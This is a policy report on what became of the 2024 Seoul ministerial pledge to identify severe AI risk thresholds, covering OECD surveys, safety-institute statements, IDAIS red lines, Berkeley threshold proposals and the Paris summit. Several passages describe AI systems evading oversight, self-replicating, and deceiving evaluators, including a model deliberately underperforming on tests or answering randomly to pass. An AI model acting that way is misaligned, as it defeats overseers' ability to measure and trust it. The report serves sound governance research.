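# What became of the Seoul pledge that governments would define severe AI risk thresholds

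## What ministers promised in Seoul in May 2024

Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement, a non-binding text on artificial intelligence (AI), on 22 May 2024, the closing day of the AI Seoul Summit. Much of the statement concerns innovation, education and access to technology. Near the end, the ministers set out a plan to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI models become severe. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, and a threshold is a point, fixed in advance, at which a model calls for extra safeguards, restrictions or a halt. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

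### The summit and the signatories

The Seoul summit was the second in a series that Britain began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI safety. France hosted the third summit, in Paris, and India the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026. Seoul was smaller than Bletchley, and *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it a "mini summit". National leaders met online on 21 May, and technology ministers met in person the next day.

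On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, and 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish safety policies that include thresholds. The governments' plan to identify thresholds appeared only in the ministers' statement, issued on 22 May. The Seoul Declaration and its annex, which the Australian Government published together with that statement in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), do not mention thresholds.

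The signatories of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) came from every inhabited continent:

- Europe: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, with the EU as a body
- The Americas: Canada, Chile, Mexico and the United States
- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- The Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
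- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea

China attended the ministers' session but did not sign. The Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily, in *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*, named China among the participants. The regulatory news service MLex, in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), reported the same day that China was present but stayed outside the agreements. According to CSIS, the organisers had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as they had at Bletchley. A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined the companies' pledge. But even if the 27 countries and the EU had carried out their plan in full, it would not have covered the Chinese government, although China is one of the main countries that develop frontier models.

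### The wording

The plan rests on four paragraphs. In paragraph 1.2 the ministers acknowledged that governments have a role, alongside companies, researchers and civil society, in identifying thresholds at which risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They went on to suggest what an assessor might weigh:

- a model's capabilities and limitations, and its propensities (what it tends to do, as distinct from what it can do)
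- the safeguards around it, and how well these hold up against attack and manipulation
- the uses and misuses that people can foresee
- the setting in which it operates, including any larger system that contains it
- its reach

The ministers introduced these criteria with "may include" and ended them with "other relevant risk factors", so they committed themselves to none of them.

In paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 the ministers named two kinds of dangerous capability. One is the capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. The other is a capability or propensity to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without human permission. The ministers left out cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and help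 to states. Three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had already published policies with capability thresholds that covered a wider range of risks, including cyberattacks and persuasion (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

The ministers' thresholds all concerned the risk a model would pose without safeguards. A model that crossed one would therefore need safeguards but would not be forbidden. The companies had pledged to define a later point, at which a severe risk that nobody has adequately reduced becomes "intolerable" and development or deployment should stop.

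The pledge and its date are in paragraph W3. The ministers first recognised competing needs to gather more data on certain risks and to turn what they already understood into proactive measures. They then wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

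The wording is loose. The deadline applies to proposals, not thresholds, and even developing the proposals is only an ambition. The ministers did not specify who would consider the proposals, and it is unclear whether they had to be considered or only drafted before the Paris summit. Elsewhere in the statement, the ministers used firmer language. They "resolve" to work together on future scientific reports about AI risk, and they are "committed" to supporting an environment for innovation.

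The ministers also gave no one the job of defining the thresholds. In paragraph 1.6 they asked their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, to share good practice and evaluation datasets and to collaborate on testing guidelines. They did not ask the institutes for thresholds, and they named no lead country or drafting group. The only set milestone was a summit in France, and French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of its five topics.

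### Legal weight

The statement does not legally bind any government. According to *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, a US State Department paper, whether a document is binding depends on the parties' intent, as reflected in their language, rather than on its title. In comments for the UN's International Law Commission, the United States quoted a standard handbook as saying that states use mandatory words such as "shall", "agree" and "undertake" when they mean to conclude a treaty. The Seoul ministers made no promise using any of these words. Australia signed the statement, and its foreign ministry, DFAT, lists joint statements among non-binding instruments in the *Guidance Note* on its practice.

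Another State Department paper, *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, says non-binding texts still carry "significant moral or political weight". A government that let the Seoul plan lapse would risk criticism, but nobody could take it to court.

### The stronger public account

Britain, which co-hosted the summit, described the outcome in bolder terms. The UK Government's press release of 22 May, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers did not use the verb "agree" anywhere in their statement or call the thresholds "shared". Under a plan to identify thresholds, each government could set its own, whereas shared thresholds require governments to agree on the same ones. Later in the release, officials paraphrased the plan more faithfully, writing that countries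 had "set the ambition of developing proposals".

The bolder version of the pledge spread in the press. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, reported that countries would develop "an internationally recognised threshold". Computer Weekly wrote in the headline of *AI Seoul Summit* that governments would set "red lines", but acknowledged in the article that the statement "lacked specificity". Strictly, a red line is a prohibition that no safeguard or benefit can justify breaking. The ministers intended something milder, since a model beyond their thresholds could be acceptable with appropriate safeguards.

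On 23 May Saqib Bhatti, a junior technology minister, told the British parliament that countries had "agreed to set thresholds" (House of Commons, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The opposition spokesman Chris Bryant asked how governments would draw up the thresholds, what legal force they would have in Britain and whether China had signed. Bhatti conceded that "these are voluntary agreements" but did not answer the questions about method or China. He later told another member that the companies' thresholds would be "divined" (presumably he said "defined") at the Paris summit. So within a day of the signing, a minister from a co-host government had led Parliament to expect that Paris would settle the matter, although nobody in Seoul had promised that it would.

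Researchers have interpreted the pledge differently. Koessler and colleagues described it as an intention to identify thresholds, which is close to the text. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that governments had announced an intent to define thresholds before Paris, though the ministers had set that target for proposals, not for the thresholds themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the broadest reading, in which states are to define thresholds and agree on the appropriate response to each. The ministers did not mention responses in W3, so a government could have done everything in that paragraph without deciding what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

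### Kinds of threshold

The ministers also left open what sort of threshold they meant. Researchers distinguish three, according to the quantity that each one measures.

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so the EU figure corresponds to roughly 53,000 such chips running for a week. Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can estimate the number before training begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify it. But compute is only a rough measure of danger. Better algorithms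 let developers reach the same capability with less computation, and refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Testers use evaluations to try to establish what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities a better guide to danger than compute, but still an imperfect one. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

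A risk threshold, in the narrow sense, limits the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues sketch a similar rule for AI, under which a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this kind of threshold the most principled but also the hardest to apply, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable.

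Their remedy is to work backwards from the tolerable risk. A regulator or company first decides how much risk it will accept, then maps the ways a model could lead to harm and works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Reaching that level triggers extra safety measures. They add that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a good reason for governments to have taken up the subject.

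The Seoul wording mixes risk thresholds with capability thresholds. The phrase "level of risk" in W3 suggests a risk threshold, while the task of defining dangerous capabilities points to capability thresholds. The criteria in paragraph 1.2 also cover safeguards and deployment. The ministers did not mention training compute.

That omission makes sense because thresholds serve different purposes. Some decide which developers or models a rule covers, while others decide when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without further protection. Compute thresholds serve the first purpose. Heim and Koessler recommend them as an initial filter for models that deserve scrutiny, and advise against using them alone to determine which safeguards a model needs. The EU figure works mostly in this way, as did the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 US executive order, which the government rescinded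 in January 2025. Crossing either threshold brought duties such as notifying the authorities and reporting test results, but did not mean that the model had been found unsafe.

The ministers in Seoul were asking when AI risks become severe. The EU and the United States had already set compute thresholds, but these did not specify when that happens. Neither does a later law that uses compute only to select the companies it covers.

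### Three tests of fulfilment

The gap between the ministers' text and the public account of it makes a single verdict on the pledge misleading. Three tests, each harder to pass than the one before, allow a fairer judgement:

1. Proposals on time: signatory governments had proposals for severe-risk thresholds before them, for consideration, by the Paris summit of February 2025.
2. A shared list: governments jointly adopted a list of the capabilities that could pose severe risks.
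3. Checkable thresholds: governments agreed thresholds whose breach an outsider could check.

None of these promises requires worldwide agreement, which the ministers could not have delivered without China. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) holds the Seoul goal to that stricter standard and reports that nobody has published a "single authoritative and universally accepted set" of thresholds.

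At minimum, W3 means producing proposals on time. A draft from a university or a company would count if governments took it up, since the ministers planned to work with both. Publishing a paper with recommendations for governments is not enough.

The shared list corresponds to the other task in W3, defining dangerous capabilities. The ministers evidently did not think they had finished this task in Seoul. They had named weapons assistance and evasion of oversight, which arguably was enough, but they recognised only that such capabilities "could" pose severe risks, and they still planned "to define" the capabilities afterwards.

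The wording of W3 does not require thresholds to be checkable, so ministers would not break their promise by failing to make them so. They would, however, disappoint the expectations that the British government raised and fall short of a standard that the companies had accepted a day earlier. Raman and colleagues quote a line from the companies' pledge that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

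The phrase "meaningfully assist" falls far short of that standard. To apply it, a tester has to know whether the person receiving help is a novice or a trained chemist, and what that person could do with a search engine and a textbook. The tester also needs a measure of improvement and a figure above which the improvement is meaningful. Raman and colleagues recommend starting with the comparison, by measuring any increase in risk against an appropriate base case. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise argues that a similar phrase, "meaningful uplift", identifies the right concern about biological weapons but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

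## Work on thresholds between Seoul and Paris, June 2024 to January 2025

In the eight months between the two summits, several groups worked on how to set thresholds for AI, and a few researchers and think tanks suggested specific ones. Two other bodies were closer to governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collected opinions on thresholds, and a new network of AI safety institutes agreed on general principles for assessing risk.

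### The OECD consultation

The OECD's staff opened a public consultation on 26 July 2024, two months after Seoul. They acted for the three co-chairs of its Expert Group on AI Futures: Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein, an official in the German Federal Chancellery. Comments were due by 10 September, but the organisers later extended the deadline to 1 October.

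The staff tied the exercise to Seoul. In the call for comments, the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, they wrote that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds". This was true of the companies, but the ministers had planned only to develop proposals. The staff then put six open questions to the public:

- which publications on the subject people had found useful
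- how far compute thresholds are appropriate for reducing risk
- which other kinds of threshold would be valuable
- how governments or companies could identify specific thresholds and measure systems against them
- what to require of a system that exceeds a threshold
- what else the OECD should keep in mind

The fourth question came nearest to the task that ministers had set themselves in Seoul, but it invited methods and not levels.

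Only 45 people replied, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) sorts their replies by theme. Compute thresholds drew the most comment. Nineteen people found them useful as a proxy for capability that a regulator can apply before a model exists, while 25 objected that compute is an imperfect guide to risk. Most of those who discussed compute thresholds (26) wanted them used only alongside other kinds. Three thought compute sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed using it.

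Among the alternatives, 19 people suggested capability thresholds, 14 suggested thresholds based on where a system operates and how many people use it, and 13 suggested risk thresholds. One respondent objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Because the participants were self-selected and wrote in free text, their replies are more useful as a collection of arguments than as a measure of opinion.

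### The expert survey

Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, Schuett and colleagues also surveyed experts. They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's own network of AI experts and 111 researchers from outside it. After three deadline extensions, 166 had taken part. Participants rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements fell under 13 questions, such as who should set thresholds, how to justify them, and what a company should do after crossing one.

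The five statements with the highest average scores and the five with the lowest were:

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| External actors should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| A company should scrutinise a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
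| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The top result supports the strictest of the three tests of the Seoul pledge, that an outsider should be able to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Respondents objected to governments deciding alone, though much less strongly than to companies doing so. They preferred a panel that also included academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They were neutral (−0.03) about governments setting outer bounds and companies setting individual thresholds.

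Opinions varied most on whether to define some thresholds by training compute. The average score was 0.28 and the standard deviation 0.97, so a typical answer was about one step on the scale from the average. The next most divisive statements were that capability thresholds should determine when to pause development (standard deviation 0.96) and that open models, whose weights anyone can download, should have separate thresholds (0.95).

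Some of the disagreement was between industry and the other respondents. Private-sector respondents leaned against using compute to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). Industry also leaned against separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), which the others favoured (0.52). Both groups agreed that a company should notify an independent public body when it crosses a capability threshold, though industry agreed less strongly (0.50 against 1.33). About a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the industry averages are based on roughly two dozen people.

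The experts were also unsure how binding a risk threshold should be. Their average response on whether exceeding a threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment, was exactly zero. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates, which is also relevant to why governments did not agree on thresholds. They acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that asking so much about the details may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

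The survey proposed no threshold for ministers to consider, stating that it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". It offered its findings as evidence for policy discussions, but the full report did not appear until 29 August 2025, more than six months after the Paris summit.

Some officials could have heard the main results earlier. On 14 November 2024, three members of the team presented preliminary findings to the OECD expert group. Delegates to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that had recently partnered with the OECD, were welcome to attend. The presenters reported agreement that thresholds should be verifiable and enforceable and that several kinds are needed, but disagreement about what should happen after a breach.

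According to the meeting summary from the OECD (2024), participants questioned when thresholds are appropriate at all. They suggested that a threshold, like a speed limit, works where risk rises substantially above a certain value, but may suit other situations less well. Some also separated two questions that are often conflated: how much risk to tolerate, which is a value judgement, and how much risk a model poses, which is a matter of measurement. Experts can help with the second question, but surveying them cannot settle the first. Ministers had accepted a role in answering both in Seoul.

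The meeting then discussed three proposals for projects in 2025. One was to take stock of red lines in high-risk industries and identify some that were technically achievable and politically feasible. Participants were polite about the proposals, but the discussion settled instead on scenarios of how AI might develop and affect society.

### The safety institutes' joint statement

The ministers in Seoul had asked their AI safety institutes to share good practice and work together on testing. Six days after the OECD meeting, on 20 November 2024, the institutes published a two-page text on how to assess the risks of advanced AI. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), they set out six aspects of a good assessment:

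1. Actionable: the results should directly inform proportionate and effective safeguards.
2. Transparent: assessors should be as open as possible about methods and results, while protecting sensitive information.
3. Comprehensive: an assessment should use several methods, cover a broad range of harms and make claims that evidence could disprove.
4. Multistakeholder: specialists from many fields, and people whom a system may affect, should contribute.
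5. Iterative: assessors should repeat the work at regular intervals, both before and after deployment.
6. Reproducible: independent evaluators should be able to repeat an assessment and check its results.

The institutes used the word "thresholds" once, under the first of the six aspects. They recommended assessments that can guide safeguards, and suggested that an assessor might compare the estimated risk with set criteria, "such as tolerance levels or thresholds". They said an assessor can define a tolerable level of risk in advance and illustrate it with scenarios in which a model would reach that level. But the institutes did not set a threshold or promise to, so a tester could satisfy all six aspects and still not know whether the measured risk was severe.

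In the text, the institutes listed earlier commitments they were following, among them the Bletchley Declaration, the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the leaders' declaration of 21 May. They did not mention the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which contained the ministers' plan. They committed themselves to building a "shared scientific basis" for risk assessments, perhaps through joint assessments. Each member remained free to conduct and apply assessments in its own way, so even a common method would not have obliged two governments to draw the same conclusion from the same result.

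### Early-warning thresholds

Western and Chinese scientists had proposed red lines for AI in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under these, no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of these things.

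A third meeting, in Venice on 6–8 September 2024, discussed enforcement. The participants included the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also took part. The dialogue thus included scientists from China, which was not part of the ministers' plan.

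IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability indicating that a model may cross or come close to a red line. Models below these levels would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment.

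The scheme puts the early warning before the red line because safeguards would come too late if a regulator acted only when a model could already copy itself without permission. The early-warning threshold would therefore have to be set at some lesser skill on the way there. The scientists described in detail what should happen above a threshold, but they did not say what that skill might be, for this red line or any other. They called instead for more scientific consensus on risks and red lines, and for an international body through which national authorities would agree on minimum safety measures, including "tripwires".

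### Requests addressed to the Paris summit

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, led the expert half of a consultation for the Paris summit, held in partnership with the French hosts. Its partners were the AI & Society Institute, Sciences Po, the civic technology company Make.org and the French Digital Council, which advises the French government. The consultation ran from 18 September to 15 November 2024, and the partners planned to present a summary to the summit's organisers in December, according to the Make.org page *AI and Democracy*.

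The organisers asked the public a broad question, which is also the title of the citizens' report: *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). More than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts contributed. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* lists five priorities, from public education to the environment. Thresholds come under the second, shared standards for safe AI, where participants supported "clear thresholds for oversight" and a report card on whether companies keep their commitments.

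The Future Society and its partners published their report in January 2025. According to Raman and colleagues, it called on the summit's participants and the safety institutes to produce a concrete roadmap that would let developers and evaluators put clear thresholds into practice. The Future Society and its partners had an official channel to the hosts, so the summit's organisers had reason to know that the work on thresholds was unfinished.

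In November, CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank on security policy, recommended several outcomes for the summit, including that governments align on thresholds for when a model needs evaluation before deployment. This was a narrower request, because such thresholds would only select models for testing.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, tied its recommendations most closely to the ministers' words. In CFG's *AI risk thresholds*, it quoted the passage in which the Seoul signatories accepted a role in identifying thresholds, and asked the governments going to Paris for four things:

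- to agree that the world needs international, standardised thresholds for advanced AI, and to commit themselves after the summit to helping to develop them
- to establish interim thresholds in qualitative terms and improve them over time
- to agree on definitions of terms such as "frontier AI" and "deception"
- to create national regulators by the end of 2025 that would apply international safety standards

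For the interim thresholds, CFG named three model capabilities drawn from existing laws and company policies: helping with biological synthesis, self-replication, and altering and improving the model's own code. It wanted to combine these with an upper limit on training compute, and cited the EU and American compute thresholds as precedents without choosing between them.

CFG argued that governments should act early because models were improving faster than the science of measuring their risks, and developers would have no common standard while governments waited for certainty. It pointed to radiology and food safety, where regulators with little experimental data have set interim limits by expert consensus and refined them later. This is a reasonable answer to those who would wait for better risk estimates, but CFG left a good deal for governments to settle. It did not say whether a model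 would have to both show a dangerous capability and exceed the compute limit, or whether either would be enough, or how much help with biological synthesis would count. If ministers had adopted its three capabilities, they would have met the second test of the Seoul pledge, a shared list, but not the third, thresholds that an outsider could check.

### The Berkeley thresholds

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, went furthest towards numerical thresholds. They held a roundtable on 12 November 2024, published a first draft of their paper that month, gathered comments at an online workshop on 16 December and released the final version in February 2025. People from government, industry, academia and civil society took part in these meetings, but did not necessarily endorse the paper's recommendations.

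The first draft covered only capabilities that a malicious user could exploit. After the comments, the researchers widened their scope to eight categories of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption.

Raman and colleagues' method for setting capability thresholds begins with a limited set of scenarios that trace how a model could lead to harm. The evaluator then chooses a base case, usually what the same person could do with an internet search, and measures how much the model adds. Raman and colleagues warn against comparing a new model only with existing models, because each release might look just slightly more dangerous than the last while the total risk kept growing. They set the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, above a merely detectable one but below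 a severe one, to leave a margin of safety, and defend the result as "good, not perfect".

The ministers' phrase "meaningfully assist" gives no figure, but the researchers propose one for weapons of mass destruction. A model crosses their threshold if it raises an attacker's estimated chance of success by at least 25 percentage points, for example from 30% to 55%, or raises experts' ratings of an attack plan's accuracy or completeness by as much. The researchers chose this figure by judgement rather than calculating it from a tolerable level of harm. They note that it roughly matches a warning level that Anthropic already used.

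Their threshold for deception illustrates the difficulties better, and it relates to the other danger the ministers named, the evasion of human oversight. Under the general version of this threshold, a model poses an intolerable risk if it can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety. For instance, such a model might deliberately do badly on a test of weapons knowledge and then help a terrorist after its release.

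Since nobody can yet detect such deception reliably, Raman and colleagues look for an ability it requires: a model must recognise that it is being tested before it can behave differently under test. An evaluator can show the model a mixture of situations from evaluations and real use and ask which is which. Random guessing would be right about half the time, and the researchers set the threshold at 60%. If a model reaches it, they recommend that the developer stop scaling the model up and treat it with serious caution, because the results of many other tests may no longer be trustworthy.

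Whether a test can show that a model has reached the 60% threshold depends partly on the number of cases. If the model gets 55 of 100 cases right, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so its true rate could be between about 45% and 65%. The researchers advise enlarging the sample when the range includes a threshold. If the model then got 550 of 1,000 cases right, the range would narrow to between about 52% and 58%, which is below the threshold.

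Raman and colleagues acknowledge that, even with a larger sample, a model that can recognise tests might deliberately answer at random, score 50% and pass. They also exempt models with "strong evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that a model pursues the aims its developers intend, but they do not specify how strong the evidence must be. They call the 60% figure preliminary and advise regulators to rely mainly on the general version, which an outsider would find much harder to check because "substantially" and "persistently" have no agreed measure.

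### Whether any of these were government proposals

Governments did not propose severe-risk thresholds in any of this work. Government institutes issued the joint statement but proposed no threshold in it. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation, but its consultation carried a disclaimer that the opinions in it did not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its member countries. IDAIS, The Future Society, CNAS, CFG and the Berkeley researchers could recommend measures to governments but could not speak for them.

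Individual governments did some work of their own. Raman and colleagues mention an October 2024 US national security memorandum that called on federal agencies to identify and prohibit "unacceptable levels of risk" from AI applications. They also cite a US Commerce Department agency's recommendation that the federal government maintain a set of risk cases and thresholds for open models. Both were domestic measures, not drafts for the other Seoul signatories to consider.

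The outside papers could still have helped to fulfil the pledge, but only if a government presented one of them to the other governments.

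## Whether the pledge was met at the Paris summit, February 2025

No government publicly proposed a threshold for severe AI risk at the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's declaration does not mention thresholds. The main discussion of them took place on 7 February, at a two-hour session for experts that the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held on a university campus outside the city.

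### A wider agenda

The first summit, at Bletchley Park, was called the AI Safety Summit. France preferred the word "action". Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* quotes an interview in which Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy on AI, explained why. She thought that talk of safety tends to focus on risks and keeps people from "being on the front foot". After two summits, the hosts also wanted to show that they were not "just meeting to meet".

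The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, says that theme aimed to consolidate ways of building trust, based on "an objective scientific consensus on safety and security issues". Work on thresholds would have fitted under this theme, but the stated aim did not include it.

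France also wanted a much larger meeting. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, compares the hosts' ambition to the UN climate conferences. Participants came from more than 100 countries, whereas 28 countries had signed the declaration at Bletchley. Much of the attention went to investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion programme for Europe. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity more than safety and risk management.

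A working group on AI governance, formed as part of the summit preparations, had the time and the government members to draft thresholds, but its task was to survey the field. It brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and it met for seven months, nearly the whole time between the Seoul and Paris summits. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's French and Indian co-chairs, Verdier and Singh, described its purpose as finding points of consensus in order to map the fields and needs of AI governance. The map included safety frameworks alongside technical standards and ethics guidelines.

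### The declaration

The declaration, titled the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, lists six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international cooperation (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories also welcomed a platform for public-interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use.

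The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to keep working on transparency. They did not mention severe risks, frontier models, chemical or biological weapons, or the evasion of human oversight.

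By "voluntary commitments" the signatories probably meant the companies' pledge, which had "commitments" in its title, though the phrase could loosely include the ministers' plan. The signatories only noted these commitments, which promised nothing about them. A favourable commentary on the summit, published on the trade and development site eTrade for all, describes noting as slightly stronger than ignoring and far weaker than endorsing. The signatories also set no new date for defining thresholds. They looked forward to several later meetings, including a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum on AI ethics, but did not ask any of them to take up the work.

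The declaration already lacked thresholds before the summit opened. On 7 February officials in Brussels sent member states a text for adoption, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its safety paragraph matches the final one word for word, and the main later changes were to the paragraph on governance. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the EU delegations voted to endorse the statement the evening before the summit, including those of five countries that had signed in Seoul (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain).

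### Who signed and who refused

Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had issued the statement at the AI Seoul Summit, 21 signed in Paris. The other six were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which had not joined the Seoul statement, signed the Paris one, but the Paris text contained nothing about severe risk.

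Britain said that it agreed with much of the declaration. It objected that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street spoke of "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), and denied that it was following Washington. The minister responsible for AI was vaguer, telling the news service MLex that there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*).

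Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Ministers told Parliament little more. The science minister, Lord Vallance, repeated the official wording in a written answer on 26 February, republished by the site Parallel Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the House of Lords on 29 April, Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove, and Vallance offered to write to her (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In July another minister, Twycross (2025), used the official wording in a letter to a peer.

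Ministers did not cite the missing thresholds in any of these replies as an example of a hard security question that the declaration avoided. The example was an obvious one, and Britain had co-hosted the summit that called for the thresholds.

The United States declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to its thinking, and commentators have had to guess at the rest. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions wide speculation that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. He also cites a Times report that the Americans had stipulated that the statement should not refer to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Thresholds were not among the reported conditions. The final text refers to the environment and the United Nations,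 so if the Americans did set those conditions, the hosts met only the one on existential risk.

### The session on thresholds

The session took place on the morning of 7 February at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris in Palaiseau, as part of a scientific conference linked to the summit. The OECD's programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), describes it as an official side event. The programme lists the Seoul ministers' "ambition to identify thresholds" among recent initiatives, alongside the OECD's own survey and the thresholds that companies had set. But it presents the morning as part of a conversation about whether thresholds could be useful, although ministers had said more than eight months earlier that they planned to identify some.

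Robert Trager, director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, opened the session together with Agnes Delaborde, who chaired the summit's working group on safety. Karine Perset, head of the OECD's AI division, presented the expert survey. Trager then moderated two panels:

- "Why (or why not) thresholds?", with Jan Brauner of the EU AI Office; Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body; Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a non-profit; Véronique Rouyer of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency; and Peng Wei, an aerospace engineer at George Washington University
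- "Setting thresholds in practice", with Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, Jade Leung of the UK AI Safety Institute, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, and Maeve Ryan of Meta

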